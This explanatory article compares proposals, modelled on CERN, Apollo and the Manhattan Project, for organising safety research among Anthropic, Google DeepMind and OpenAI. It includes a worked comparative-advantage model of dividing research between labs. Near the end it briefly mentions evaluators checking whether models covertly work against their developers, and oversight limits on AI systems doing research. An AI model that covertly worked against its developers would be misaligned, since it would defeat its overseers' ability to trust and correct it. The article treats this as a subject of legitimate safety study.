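# Proposals to give leading AI labs different roles in safety research, modelled on CERN and Apollo

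## The proposals and the scientific projects they take as models

Safety research in artificial intelligence (AI) is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Much of it takes place inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposals for reorganising the work usually name Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These three labs compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and each runs its own safety research alongside its commercial business.

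Since 2017, scientists, executives and policy writers have suggested other arrangements, most of them named after famous projects. Some want a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Others want an Apollo programme or a Manhattan Project. The proposals reflect two different ideas about who should do the work. Under *role assignment*, the labs continue to do it, and each takes on a different line of safety research or a different institutional model, according to its strengths. A *pooled institution* would be a new body, outside any one lab, that does safety research for all of them.

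Much has been written about joint institutions, but almost nothing about assigning different roles to different labs. No published text appears to give Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a historical model each. Different writers have proposed only parts of the idea, usually for other purposes.

### The three labs

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is rich and has its own data centres and line of AI chips. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its in-house group Google Brain in 2023. The lab's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

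OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. Microsoft owns a large minority stake and has long supplied much of the computing power. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its charter promises that if another project that shares its values and its concern for safety comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this unusual promise in its case for cooperation.

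Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, in 2021. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in it and supply it with chips and cloud computing. Google thus owns part of Anthropic and all of one of the other two labs. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* describes safety research as urgent and calls for support from a wide range of public and private bodies.

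All three companies publish frameworks that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities in their models, and *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares the 2025 versions. Each framework covers how a company handles its own systems, and none divides research among companies.

### Big science, top-down and bottom-up

The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term *big science* in 1961 for research that requires large shared resources, many collaborators and heavy infrastructure. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how the AI safety field might organise itself, adds that such research usually involves both basic science and engineering, and that government has to take part even when it does not lead it.

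The essay sorts such projects by who starts them. A top-down project begins with a government that wants to compete or cooperate with other states. The government gathers the talent and sets a narrow goal. A bottom-up project begins with scientists who want an instrument that no single group could afford. They pool their resources and jointly ask governments for the rest of the money. Each contributor gets a share in the result.

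CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is the usual example of the bottom-up kind. Twelve European states founded it near Geneva in 1954, and its members jointly fund particle accelerators, the largest of which is now the Large Hadron Collider. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that CERN holds about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of data from that collider. That scale helps explain why no university would try to build such a collider alone.

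The Apollo programme first landed people on the Moon in July 1969. President Kennedy had set the goal in 1961, with the end of the decade as the deadline. NASA, the American space agency, ran the programme, and private contractors built most of the hardware.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and spread the work over closed sites such as Los Alamos in New Mexico. Its scientists tested the first weapon in July 1945.

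The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and sequenced nearly all human DNA. Sequencing centres in six countries divided up the genome and released their data openly. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the US National Institutes of Health began the project in partnership with the Department of Energy. The article recommends the project to the United States as a roadmap for leading on AI while working with other countries.

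ITER, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they contribute largely by making components and shipping them to the site. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) names ITER, along with CERN, as a model for global collaboration on AI safety research.

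The essay on big science classifies the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as top-down, and Apollo clearly belongs with them. The classification is rough, though. Biologists argued for and against a genome project for several years before Congress funded one. Fusion physicists wanted a bigger machine, but it took a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev to start ITER. Most large projects need both support from scientists and a government with a reason to pay, and a useful question is which of the two defines the goal.

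Writers on AI who borrow these names rarely have all this history in mind. They usually mean one of three simplified patterns. In the *CERN model*, several parties pay for and share one expensive facility, where researchers do civilian work and publish what they find. In the *Apollo model*, one sponsor sets a concrete goal and a deadline and pays many contractors to reach it. In the *Manhattan model*, a state runs a secret crash programme with a single technical goal.

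AI safety is not yet big science on any of these patterns, and *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* gives three reasons. The field has no common infrastructure, because the labs own most of the machines and models and keep them behind what the essay describes as a mounting wall of secrecy. It has no common goal as definite as building a bomb or sequencing a genome, since each lab has its own priorities and academics and governments have others. It also lacks a settled science, and researchers formulate even the basic problem in different ways. The essay is one scientist's reading of the field and offers no measurements, but the lack of a common goal is hard to dispute and weakens the comparison with Apollo. NASA could write a specification for a lunar module and ask firms to bid on it, whereas nobody can yet write one for a safe AI system.

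### From a CERN for AI to a CERN for AGI

Later writers usually trace the idea of a CERN for AI to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a persistent critic of the methods that dominate AI. In a *New York Times* article of July 2017, he wrote that he looked "with envy at my peers in high-energy physics", a line quoted in *CERN for AI*, an overview of the idea. He thought university laboratories were too small for the problems he cared about and company laboratories were too close to their employers' products. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), he wanted a body on CERN's scale because it would share its results with the whole world, have room for many scientists from different disciplines, and have the money for ambitious foundational work. The survey also records that Marcus made the call alone. Two other European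 plans of the period, one for a European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems and one for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, were backed by open letters.

Marcus's proposal had little to do with safety. He thought that AI had stalled and that a big public laboratory could get it moving again. Most of the people who took up the phrase after 2022 worried instead that AI was moving too fast for anyone to control. This change in purpose led to a fair amount of later confusion.

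Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the best-known of them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* quotes an older remark of his that "we'll need a CERN for AGI for international coordination on safety research". In January 2026, he said a pause in AI development was out of reach for the moment because it would be no use for one company, one country or even the whole West to pause unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards, and international cooperation was "a little bit tricky". He connected that agreement with a rigorous scientific approach to the last steps towards AGI. In these remarks, which come from interviews and talks, he doesn't specify a budget, membership or site, or make clear whether the scientists would study other people's models or build the decisive one themselves.

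His detailed proposal, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) dates to 14 July 2026, was more modest. It called for a standards body for frontier AI, funded by industry and overseen by the US federal government, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers and investment firms police themselves. By mid-September OpenAI was saying that it had joined Anthropic and Google in working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three meant to go ahead without the government oversight in the original plan and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Unlike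 a CERN, a standards body checks finished systems against a rule. It may need a good deal of research to do that well, but nobody has proposed it as the place where researchers work out how to make AI safe.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* quotes Hassabis but reaches a different conclusion, that governments should first set up an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, and let technical work grow inside it. Its precedent is the protection of the ozone layer, where political agreement came first and provided a framework for the technical work. States signed a general convention in Vienna in 1985 and a protocol with actual limits in Montreal two years later, then tightened the limits step by step after expert reviews. The memo makes an exception for a joint project that brings together DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and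 comes as a credible package with a pause, as in the slowdown version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of near-future AI development.

### Three institutions under one name

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) points out that a CERN for AI could have quite different technical objectives. Distinguishing between them clarifies much of the literature.

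In one version of the proposal, an international institution would build frontier models itself, taking on a significant share of the most advanced AI development. Sastry and colleagues suggest this could be more efficient, because if every additional frontier developer brings large upfront risks to safety and security, guarding one site well may be easier than guarding many. To give members use of a model, the institution could transfer its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training, over a secure system to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. The licensee could sell access to the model or adapt it for particular uses. Sastry and colleagues also give a counterargument, which supports leaving the work in three separate labs. Several developers making parallel bets on safety and security may innovate faster than one, and some of what each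 learns will reach the others.

A CERN-style institution could instead produce public goods. Sastry and colleagues call this a "CERN for AI for Good" and give clean energy, medical research and the sustainable development goals as examples. Such an institution might never train a frontier model or study how one fails.

A "CERN for AI" could also be a "CERN for AI Safety", which would produce better understanding and control of how AI systems behave. Only this version is a pooled institution for safety research.

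Marcus's laboratory is closest to the public-goods version. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, uses "CERN for AI" to mean the frontier-model version. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* defines it as pooling many countries' and companies' resources into one civilian development effort. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes up a call by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and designs a new European body controlled by its member countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the safety version, describing an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER. Hassabis's CERN for AGI could be the frontier-model version or the safety version, depending on which of his remarks one takes as the definition.

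An institution that trains frontier models would compete with the three labs or replace them, whereas one that does safety research would be closer to a supplier. A safety institution can only work if the labs cooperate, because they own the systems that most need study. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, says a new organisation would need privileged access to the labs' best models, their training data, and other material about design and operation. The three labs have already promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts how much those voluntary promises will mean without regulation. It suggests that a CERN for AI might be well placed to broker the access and let researchers compare different companies' systems. CERN does not have to negotiate this kind of access, because its members have owned the accelerator together from the start.

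*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* also proposes a CERN for AI, but by the slowest route. It argues that if governments create a big science of AI safety, they will probably do so from the top down, after a serious accident or in a race with another state. If the trigger were a big engineering advance, the labs' short-term aims would set the agenda. The essay argues that only a breakthrough in basic science is likely to bring researchers together from below, and that academics cannot currently mobilise on that scale. It therefore recommends starting with what historians of science call trading zones, small collaborations in which people from different disciplines develop a common language for one narrow problem. That problem might be a single assumption in a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe enough to use. Enough of these groups, linked together, could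 eventually ask with some authority for shared computing and access. The essay does not specify how many groups would be enough or give a timetable, and the lack of a timetable is a serious gap in a field where many people expect the decisive systems within a few years. Its answer, that shared infrastructure would reduce duplicated effort, only applies once the infrastructure exists.

### Manhattan Projects and Apollo programmes

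The Manhattan comparison appeals to writers who think time is short. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposes a "San Francisco Project", named after the city where much of the industry is based. It would have the wartime project's urgency, but its aim would be for the best available minds to work out how to build AI safely before anyone builds AGI. The article also lists the International Space Station, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, CERN and the American defence research agency DARPA as inspiration. These five differ greatly in how they are run, who funds them and what they publish, and the article draws on their prestige without choosing among them.

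Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington, was more specific. He made his case in *Politico Magazine* in May 2023 and presented it again in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. Hammond concedes that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics that seldom deserves the hype. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks that powerful systems, without assurances that people can control them, are more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and because AGI may arrive soon. His project would have five functions:

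1. It would bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and head off an arms race.
2. It would build data centres under government ownership and high security, with no connection to outside networks.
3. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test their riskier models inside secure facilities.
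4. It would give academics and other outside scientists a place to study the inner workings of large models.
5. It would run a cloud platform on which the government could train advanced models for its own needs.

Unlike any of the proposals under the CERN heading, Hammond's plan would have the state compel labs to work together. He names the same three labs that role assignment would involve, but he would not divide the work between them. All three would take part in the same programme under the same rules. The plan's fourth function is closer to CERN than to the Manhattan Project of its title, because the original project kept outside scientists out.

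The best-known government version has little to do with safety research. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to develop AGI. Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (formerly the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer) replied in 2025 that the commission had the wrong model. They agree that the United States should lead in AGI and should think of this as a large national effort, but they consider the Manhattan Project too narrow and call copying it a strategic mistake. Apollo, they argue, drew on the whole of society, and a programme of that breadth would do more for American safety, security and prosperity.

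The dispute between Manhattan and Apollo in this exchange is about how to win a competition. Both sides aim to build AGI, and safety is listed among the benefits. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what such a project would need in order to be safe. It includes a research plan for the stage when AI systems do much of the research themselves. The project's board would approve hard limits on the systems' authority, oversight would increase as they sped up the work, and part of their effort would go to improving safety as well as capability. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) questions the use of such models and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

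Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg and later became head of Microsoft's AI division, used the Apollo name for a different proposal. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he called for an Apollo programme for technical safety in both AI and biology. He suggested a law that would require frontier companies to spend a fixed share of their research and development budgets on safety, set at 20 per cent or more. The companies would also report their important findings to a government working group, so that others could track and share the progress.

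Suleyman's plan would change the labs' structure the least. Each lab would keep its own researchers and choose its own problems, and the law would settle only how much it spends and what it must disclose. The plan lacks most features of the Apollo model, including a single sponsor, a deadline and a goal equivalent to the Moon landing. Suleyman takes from Apollo the scale of the commitment, while Chessen and Martell take the breadth of participation. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* draws its lesson from the order of work, since NASA worked towards the landing through a sequence of tests between 1961 and 1969. All three readings have a basis in the history, but they would produce very different institutions, so a reader can learn very little about a plan from the phrase "an Apollo programme for AI".

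### What role assignment would take from these proposals

A scheme that gave each lab its own role would have to settle several matters that the pooled proposals can leave aside. Someone would have to divide safety research into parts that separate teams can pursue, and judge which lab should take each part. The sensible criterion is *comparative advantage*, which a lab has in a task when it can do that task by giving up less other work than another lab would. A lab could be the best of the three at everything and still do the most good by concentrating on one thing. Whether a division of labour leaves every lab better off, or leaves each with a third of what it needs, also depends on *transfer*, the share of one lab's safety findings that another lab can use on its own models.

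The documented proposals contain parts of a plan for giving labs different roles in safety research. Hammond and *A CERN for AI is a distraction* both describe the three labs inside one arrangement, but neither gives them separate tasks. Suleyman proposes a way to fund research inside each lab and a channel for sharing the findings. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* observes that each lab already follows its own priorities, which suggests that some division of work exists without anyone having planned it. This is weaker than assigning roles and may leave gaps that no lab has a reason to fill.

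The labs' statements about themselves do not support pairing particular labs with CERN or Apollo. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about CERN, but he wants an international institution and has not offered his own company as its core. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of February 2026 describes several of its most important security goals as "moonshot R&D projects". These are goals for Anthropic's own security, which is only one part of what makes an AI system safe. OpenAI's charter conflicts with the idea of separate roles, since a company that drops its own effort to assist a rival's is in practice merging with it and no longer has a role of its own.

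These texts also leave open who would assign the roles. A government could do it, along the lines of Hammond's plan. The labs could agree among themselves, although *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports concern within the labs that working with competitors would attract antitrust regulators' attention. A funder could try to get the same result with grants, but the labs are so large that the grants would have to be enormous.

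### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals by who does the work, who pays and what the work produces. Proposals that share a name often differ widely on these points, while some with different names are similar. Role assignment is listed as an idea without an author. For the plans with the least detail, the entries are based on the scientific project each plan takes as its model.

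| Proposal | Who does the work | Who pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role assignment | Each lab, in a different role | Open; the labs by default | Safety research |
| Suleyman's Apollo programme | Each lab, on problems it chooses | The labs, under a legal minimum | Safety research |
| Hammond's Manhattan Project | The labs together, under federal direction, with outside scientists | Federal government, with the labs' own staff and models | Safety research, plus models for government use |
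| Hassabis's standards body | A new body that the labs support | Mostly industry | Tests and standards |
| Marcus's CERN for AI | A new international laboratory | Governments, as at CERN | Basic AI research |
| Hassabis's CERN for AGI | An international collaboration | Open | Safety research, possibly a frontier model |
| Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project | A new body with access to the labs' models | Open; governments need not be the only members | Safety research |
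| *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* | Academic scientists in linked groups, later a shared institution | Governments, at the scientists' request | Basic and safety research |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A single civilian project | Many countries and companies | Frontier model |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | A new European body | Member countries | Research and frontier models |
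| US-China commission's Manhattan-like programme | A national programme | Federal government | Frontier model (AGI) |
| Chessen and Martell's Apollo programme | A national programme across society | Federal government, as with Apollo | Frontier model (AGI) |

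## Arguments for and against dividing safety research among labs

The case for role assignment is easy to assemble from what advocates of cooperation between labs already say. It has three premises:

1. The labs have different strengths in safety research.
2. When two labs do the same research separately, the second effort is mostly waste.
3. A lab can use another lab's safety findings on its own models.

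If all three premises are true, the labs would get more safety research from the same number of people by specialising in different areas and sharing their results. The first premise can be checked against the labs' research records. Felstead (2025) comes close to asserting the other two in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He argues that labs that exchanged alignment methods and evaluation metrics would adopt good techniques sooner, avoid redundant work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. He doesn't propose separate research roles, and he mentions comparative advantage only to say that cooperating labs would still compete on their products.

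### What specialisation gains

In a hypothetical illustration of the argument, labs A and B each have 10 researcher-years to divide between interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour). In a year, a researcher at A can produce 6 units of interpretability or 3 of evaluation, while a researcher at B can produce 2 units of either.

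Lab A is better than lab B at both interpretability and evaluation, but A gives up two units of interpretability for each unit of evaluation it produces, while B gives up only one. B therefore has the comparative advantage in evaluation and can still contribute by specialising in it.

Suppose each lab splits its time evenly. Lab A makes 30 units of interpretability research and 15 of evaluation, and Lab B makes 10 of each, for a total of 40 and 25. If Lab B instead does only evaluation, it makes 20 units. Lab A can make the other 5 in one and two-thirds years and spend the rest of its time on interpretability, making 50 units. Together the labs make 10 more units of interpretability than before and the same amount of evaluation, without hiring anyone.

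The gain comes entirely from the difference in ratios. If B's researchers could produce 2 units of interpretability or 1 of evaluation, B would be a third as productive as A at both, and reassigning work between them would not increase total output. The case for assigning roles therefore depends on the labs having different relative strengths, and evidence that one lab has the best safety team overall doesn't support it.

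### Who gets the benefit

A larger total of findings helps a lab little if it can't use the other lab's work. Let *t*, for transfer, be the share of the other lab's findings that it can use, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a lab is only as safe as its weaker line of research, because neither good tests nor knowledge of a model's internals can make up for a lack of the other.

With an even split, A has 30 + 10*t* units of interpretability and 15 + 10*t* of evaluation, so its safety is 15 + 10*t*. With roles, it has 50 units of interpretability but only 5 + 20*t* of evaluation, so its safety is 5 + 20*t*, which is lower for every *t* below 1 and equal at 1. B's safety with an even split is 10 + 15*t*. With roles, B has 50*t* units of interpretability and 20 + 5*t* of evaluation. Roles make B safer once 50*t* exceeds 10 + 15*t*, at *t* above 2/7 (about 0.29), and B remains safer than with an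 even split until *t* reaches 1, where the two are equal.

Dividing the work increases output, but in this example the weaker lab gets the gain and the stronger lab, A, ends up worse off. A would have good reason to refuse, or to ask for something in return.

The labs could avoid part of A's loss, because the plan put the whole gain into interpretability, which A already had plenty of. If A instead spent about 4.4 years on evaluation and 5.6 on interpretability, while B still did only evaluation, the pair would make 33⅓ units of each. A would then gain once *t* passed 1/6, and B once it passed 6/11, or about 0.55. The table gives each lab's safety, measured by its weaker line, under the even split, the first division and this balanced one.

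| Transfer *t* | A, even split | A, first division | A, balanced division | B, even split | B, first division | B, balanced division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 13.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 17.5 | 10 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 23.3 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.75 | 22.5 | 20 | 28.3 | 21.3 | 23.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 33.3 | 25 | 25 | 33.3 |

Both labs can benefit from dividing the work if someone designs the division around the line of research in short supply and more than about half of each lab's findings carry over to the other.

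This result depends heavily on the weaker-line assumption. If the two lines could substitute for each other, so that a lab's safety was their sum, A would gain 10 units from the first division at any level of transfer and B would gain 10*t*. Most of the disagreement about role assignment could come from this difference in assumptions. People who think of safety research as a common stock of knowledge will see a clear benefit in dividing it, while those who think of it as a set of separate defences, each of which a lab needs, will want to know *t* before agreeing.

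In practice, *t* would also vary between lines of research. Test questions can be used on almost any model that accepts text. An interpretability result describes the inside of one model, and even if the method carries over, another lab must repeat much of the work on its own weights. Secrecy lowers transfer further, and specialisation may too. Under the first division, B has no interpretability researchers left, so nobody there is well placed to read A's results critically or adapt them to B's models. The threshold of 2/7 assumes a fixed *t*, so it probably overstates the case for the plan.

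### Replication and backup

The second premise is doubtful because scientists find mistakes by repeating work. If only one lab develops a method, it may never learn where the method fails. Felstead similarly argues that labs should test one another's models because each lab has its own blind spots.

A defender of roles can reply that checking a result usually takes less work than finding it, and that a plan can set time aside for checking. In the example, for every year that B moves from evaluation to checking A's interpretability work, A has to spend two-thirds of a year making up the lost evaluation, and so produces 4 fewer units of interpretability. Since the original gain was 10 units, B could spend two and a half years, a quarter of its time, on replication before the gain disappeared. With an even split, B spends five years on interpretability but doesn't necessarily test any of A's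 findings. On balance, I think assigning roles is still worthwhile when time is set aside for replication, unless the differences between the labs are small.

A specialist lab can also fail or change its priorities. If A dropped interpretability under the first division, the pair's output in that line would fall from 50 units to none, whereas with an even split B would still produce 10. OpenAI has shown how quickly a commitment can lapse. In 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the pledge as an early promise of this kind. Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, blames competition for changes of direction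 at all three labs: DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable.

The time set aside for replication would also help here, because it would keep some people at B who know the subject. But they couldn't replace A quickly, because there are few of them and, in the example, they are a third as productive as A's researchers. A sensible plan would therefore require each lab to keep a minimum effort in every line of research and let it specialise only with its remaining effort.

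### Paying for findings that rivals can use

Published safety findings are a fair example of what economists call a public good, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily be shut out of. A lab bears the whole cost of producing them but gets only part of the benefit, so each lab tends to spend less on them than would be best for the labs as a group. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues expect safety research to be underfunded by default for this reason.

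The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, or are too diffuse or delayed to trace to a company, which weakens AI companies' incentive to prevent them. Competition weakens it further, since a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exploratory safety research also has high upfront fixed costs and large spillovers, a combination that usually justifies public grants.

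Giving labs different roles increases the temptation to free-ride. Dividing the work is worthwhile only when labs can readily use each other's findings, but that also lets a lab do little and wait for the others' results. In ordinary trade, a partner who doesn't deliver loses access to the goods. Withholding safety findings from a rival lab would be a poor punishment, because it would make that lab's models more dangerous to everybody.

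Some ways of funding the work rely less on goodwill. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, suggest agreements under which labs commit a percentage of profits or research hours to safety, and prizes worth millions or even billions of dollars for major breakthroughs. Under a more unusual proposal in the insurance paper, the law would require AI firms to buy cover from a mutual insurer that they own jointly. This would in effect make them join a shared venture in safety research and pay for that public good through their premiums. None of these schemes requires labs to have fixed roles, but any of them could fund such roles.

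More effective safety research may reduce risk less than expected, because labs can respond by racing faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that race for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Its "safety yield" is roughly how much protection a given safety effort provides, and assigning labs different roles is in effect a proposal to raise it. A higher yield lowers the risk in every version of the model, but the racing labs also speed up. In one case, they raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent. Across the higher yields, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain.

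In the same model, if a poor division of research cuts the yield to three-quarters of its starting value, racing labs put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 89 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also holds the labs' safety effort fixed, so it leaves out free-riding. It is still a reason to discount any estimate of the gains from specialisation, because labs may use some of those gains to move faster.

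### Work that a lab can't hand over

Each lab has to secure its own models, whatever its role. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including the three labs, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Each company commits to running internal controls during training and deployment, having a team oversee them, and having an outside party assess its practices. The European Union makes safety a legal duty. Felstead notes that under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report on them.

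A lab with the interpretability role would thus still need evaluators, and vice versa. The usual answer is that these duties concern particular models, whereas role assignment concerns research into new methods, and a lab can test its own models with a method it didn't invent. I find this convincing up to a point, but it means that dividing the research would bring a smaller benefit. If model-specific work took half of each lab's 10 researcher-years, in the same proportions as before, the labs could divide only the other half, and the gain in the example would fall from 10 units to 5. Model-specific work also limits how far anyone can specialise, because the people who secure a lab's own models need to understand every line of research they draw on.

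### Safety methods that raise capability

Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful to customers, or easier to improve. Ellen thinks this is one reason people should not do technical safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic at all. He argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other researchers ideas for building those capabilities.

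His post is an opinion piece and has no measurements. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that lists jobs at the labs, disagreed in the comments. In its own guidance, the organisation calls the line between safety and capability research "extremely fuzzy" and says that much work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous. Another commenter thought the labs would build powerful systems anyway and that it was better to have people who care about safety working there.

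As an argument against safety research in general, Ellen's point applies equally to labs with and without assigned roles. It also raises a narrower problem for assigning roles. If only some lines of safety research bring commercial benefits, every lab will want those lines, and the labs that get them will have a reason to keep their best findings to themselves. Labs would then share fewer of the most valuable findings.

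Gan models a single lab, overseen by a regulator, that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules he tested, committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works is only slightly worse than waiting, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case the regulator learns something important by waiting, because the spillover changes which allocations it can accept. Gan's rules allocate compute and don't cover which lab studies what. Still, by analogy, the labs could settle roles early in lines of research with few commercial uses and should be slower to fix the rest.

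### An AI Safety Project outside the labs

A pooled institution would avoid some of this bargaining by moving the research out of the labs. Ho and ten co-authors, several of whom then worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describe one called the AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It would recruit leading experts to work together on making advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. It would also need a lot of compute, strong engineering staff, and access to advanced models, which it would get through agreements with the leading developers.

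Ho and colleagues expect the project to speed up safety research through its scale, resources and coordination, and to attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else. They think the first members would be those most worried about the risks, such as the American and British governments, the labs and civil society groups, and that membership would widen later. The project would publish its safety findings. Its members could own any commercially valuable by-products jointly, or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join.

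The paper identifies two main difficulties. First, the project might draw safety researchers away from the labs that build frontier models. This would leave the labs with less expertise, and safety research may go best alongside frontier development. Ho and colleagues propose that safety staff at the labs hold dual appointments or advisory posts in the project. Second, researchers with enough access to study a model properly might also be able to copy it or work out how to rebuild it, so labs may refuse access, and dangerous technology may spread if they agree.

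How much access researchers need to a model depends partly on what they study. Ho and colleagues say that researchers can work on evaluations through an API, the interface paying customers use to send requests to a model. Interpretability research requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. They also suggest restricting membership, dividing up information inside the project and controlling how researchers access the models. Because of the access problem and the competition for experts, they say, it "remains to be seen" whether such a project is the most effective way to make technical progress on safety.

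Since 2023, the access condition has come to look less hopeless, at least for a few trusted outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal resources, which may include saved versions of models, source code and training data. The four have different tasks. For example, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. This is a kind of division of labour, and it largely avoids the transfer problem for OpenAI because the specialists work directly on its models. But OpenAI chose the assessors itself, under political pressure by its own account, and access to one company's systems is still far less than the project would need.

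Seger and colleagues warn in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that such joint research could spread dual-use knowledge, which can serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes, and could weaken the leading labs' incentive to do their own safety research. They also see large benefits, including more resources for safety research and a lower cost for each participant. They suggest remedies similar to those of Ho and colleagues: involving the labs' own safety researchers through dual appointments or advisory positions, restricting membership carefully, and maintaining strong information security.

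The warning applies to role assignment too, since a lab that relies on a rival for interpretability has little reason to pay for its own. Dual appointments are a good answer to this problem. A researcher who spends half the week at a lab can adapt the shared findings to the lab's models, and the lab keeps someone who understands those findings. But the researcher also carries knowledge in both directions, so dual appointments don't stop dual-use knowledge from spreading and could make it harder to contain. The membership and security rules have to address that risk. Neither paper offers evidence that labs would cut back their own research, and labs' legal duties and customers give them some reason not to.

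### Whether competing labs can set a common agenda

Both arrangements assume that someone can decide what to research. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues that the labs should not be the ones to decide. They produce the most research and have the closest links with government, so they would have the most influence over any shared programme. But competition divides them and pushes them all towards short-term results. They increasingly hire engineers to extend their existing research programmes, and put less effort into scientific foundations. A common agenda from the labs would therefore reflect the industry's immediate needs, and its content would depend on which lab was ahead.

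The essay adds that the labs' fellowships and access programmes may make this worse, since they reward outside researchers for framing the problem as the labs do. The eventual danger is that a threat arises which nobody was studying, because the field, though large and well funded, had too narrow a focus. Biologists raised a similar objection to the Human Genome Project, arguing that a goal set by government would stifle curiosity.

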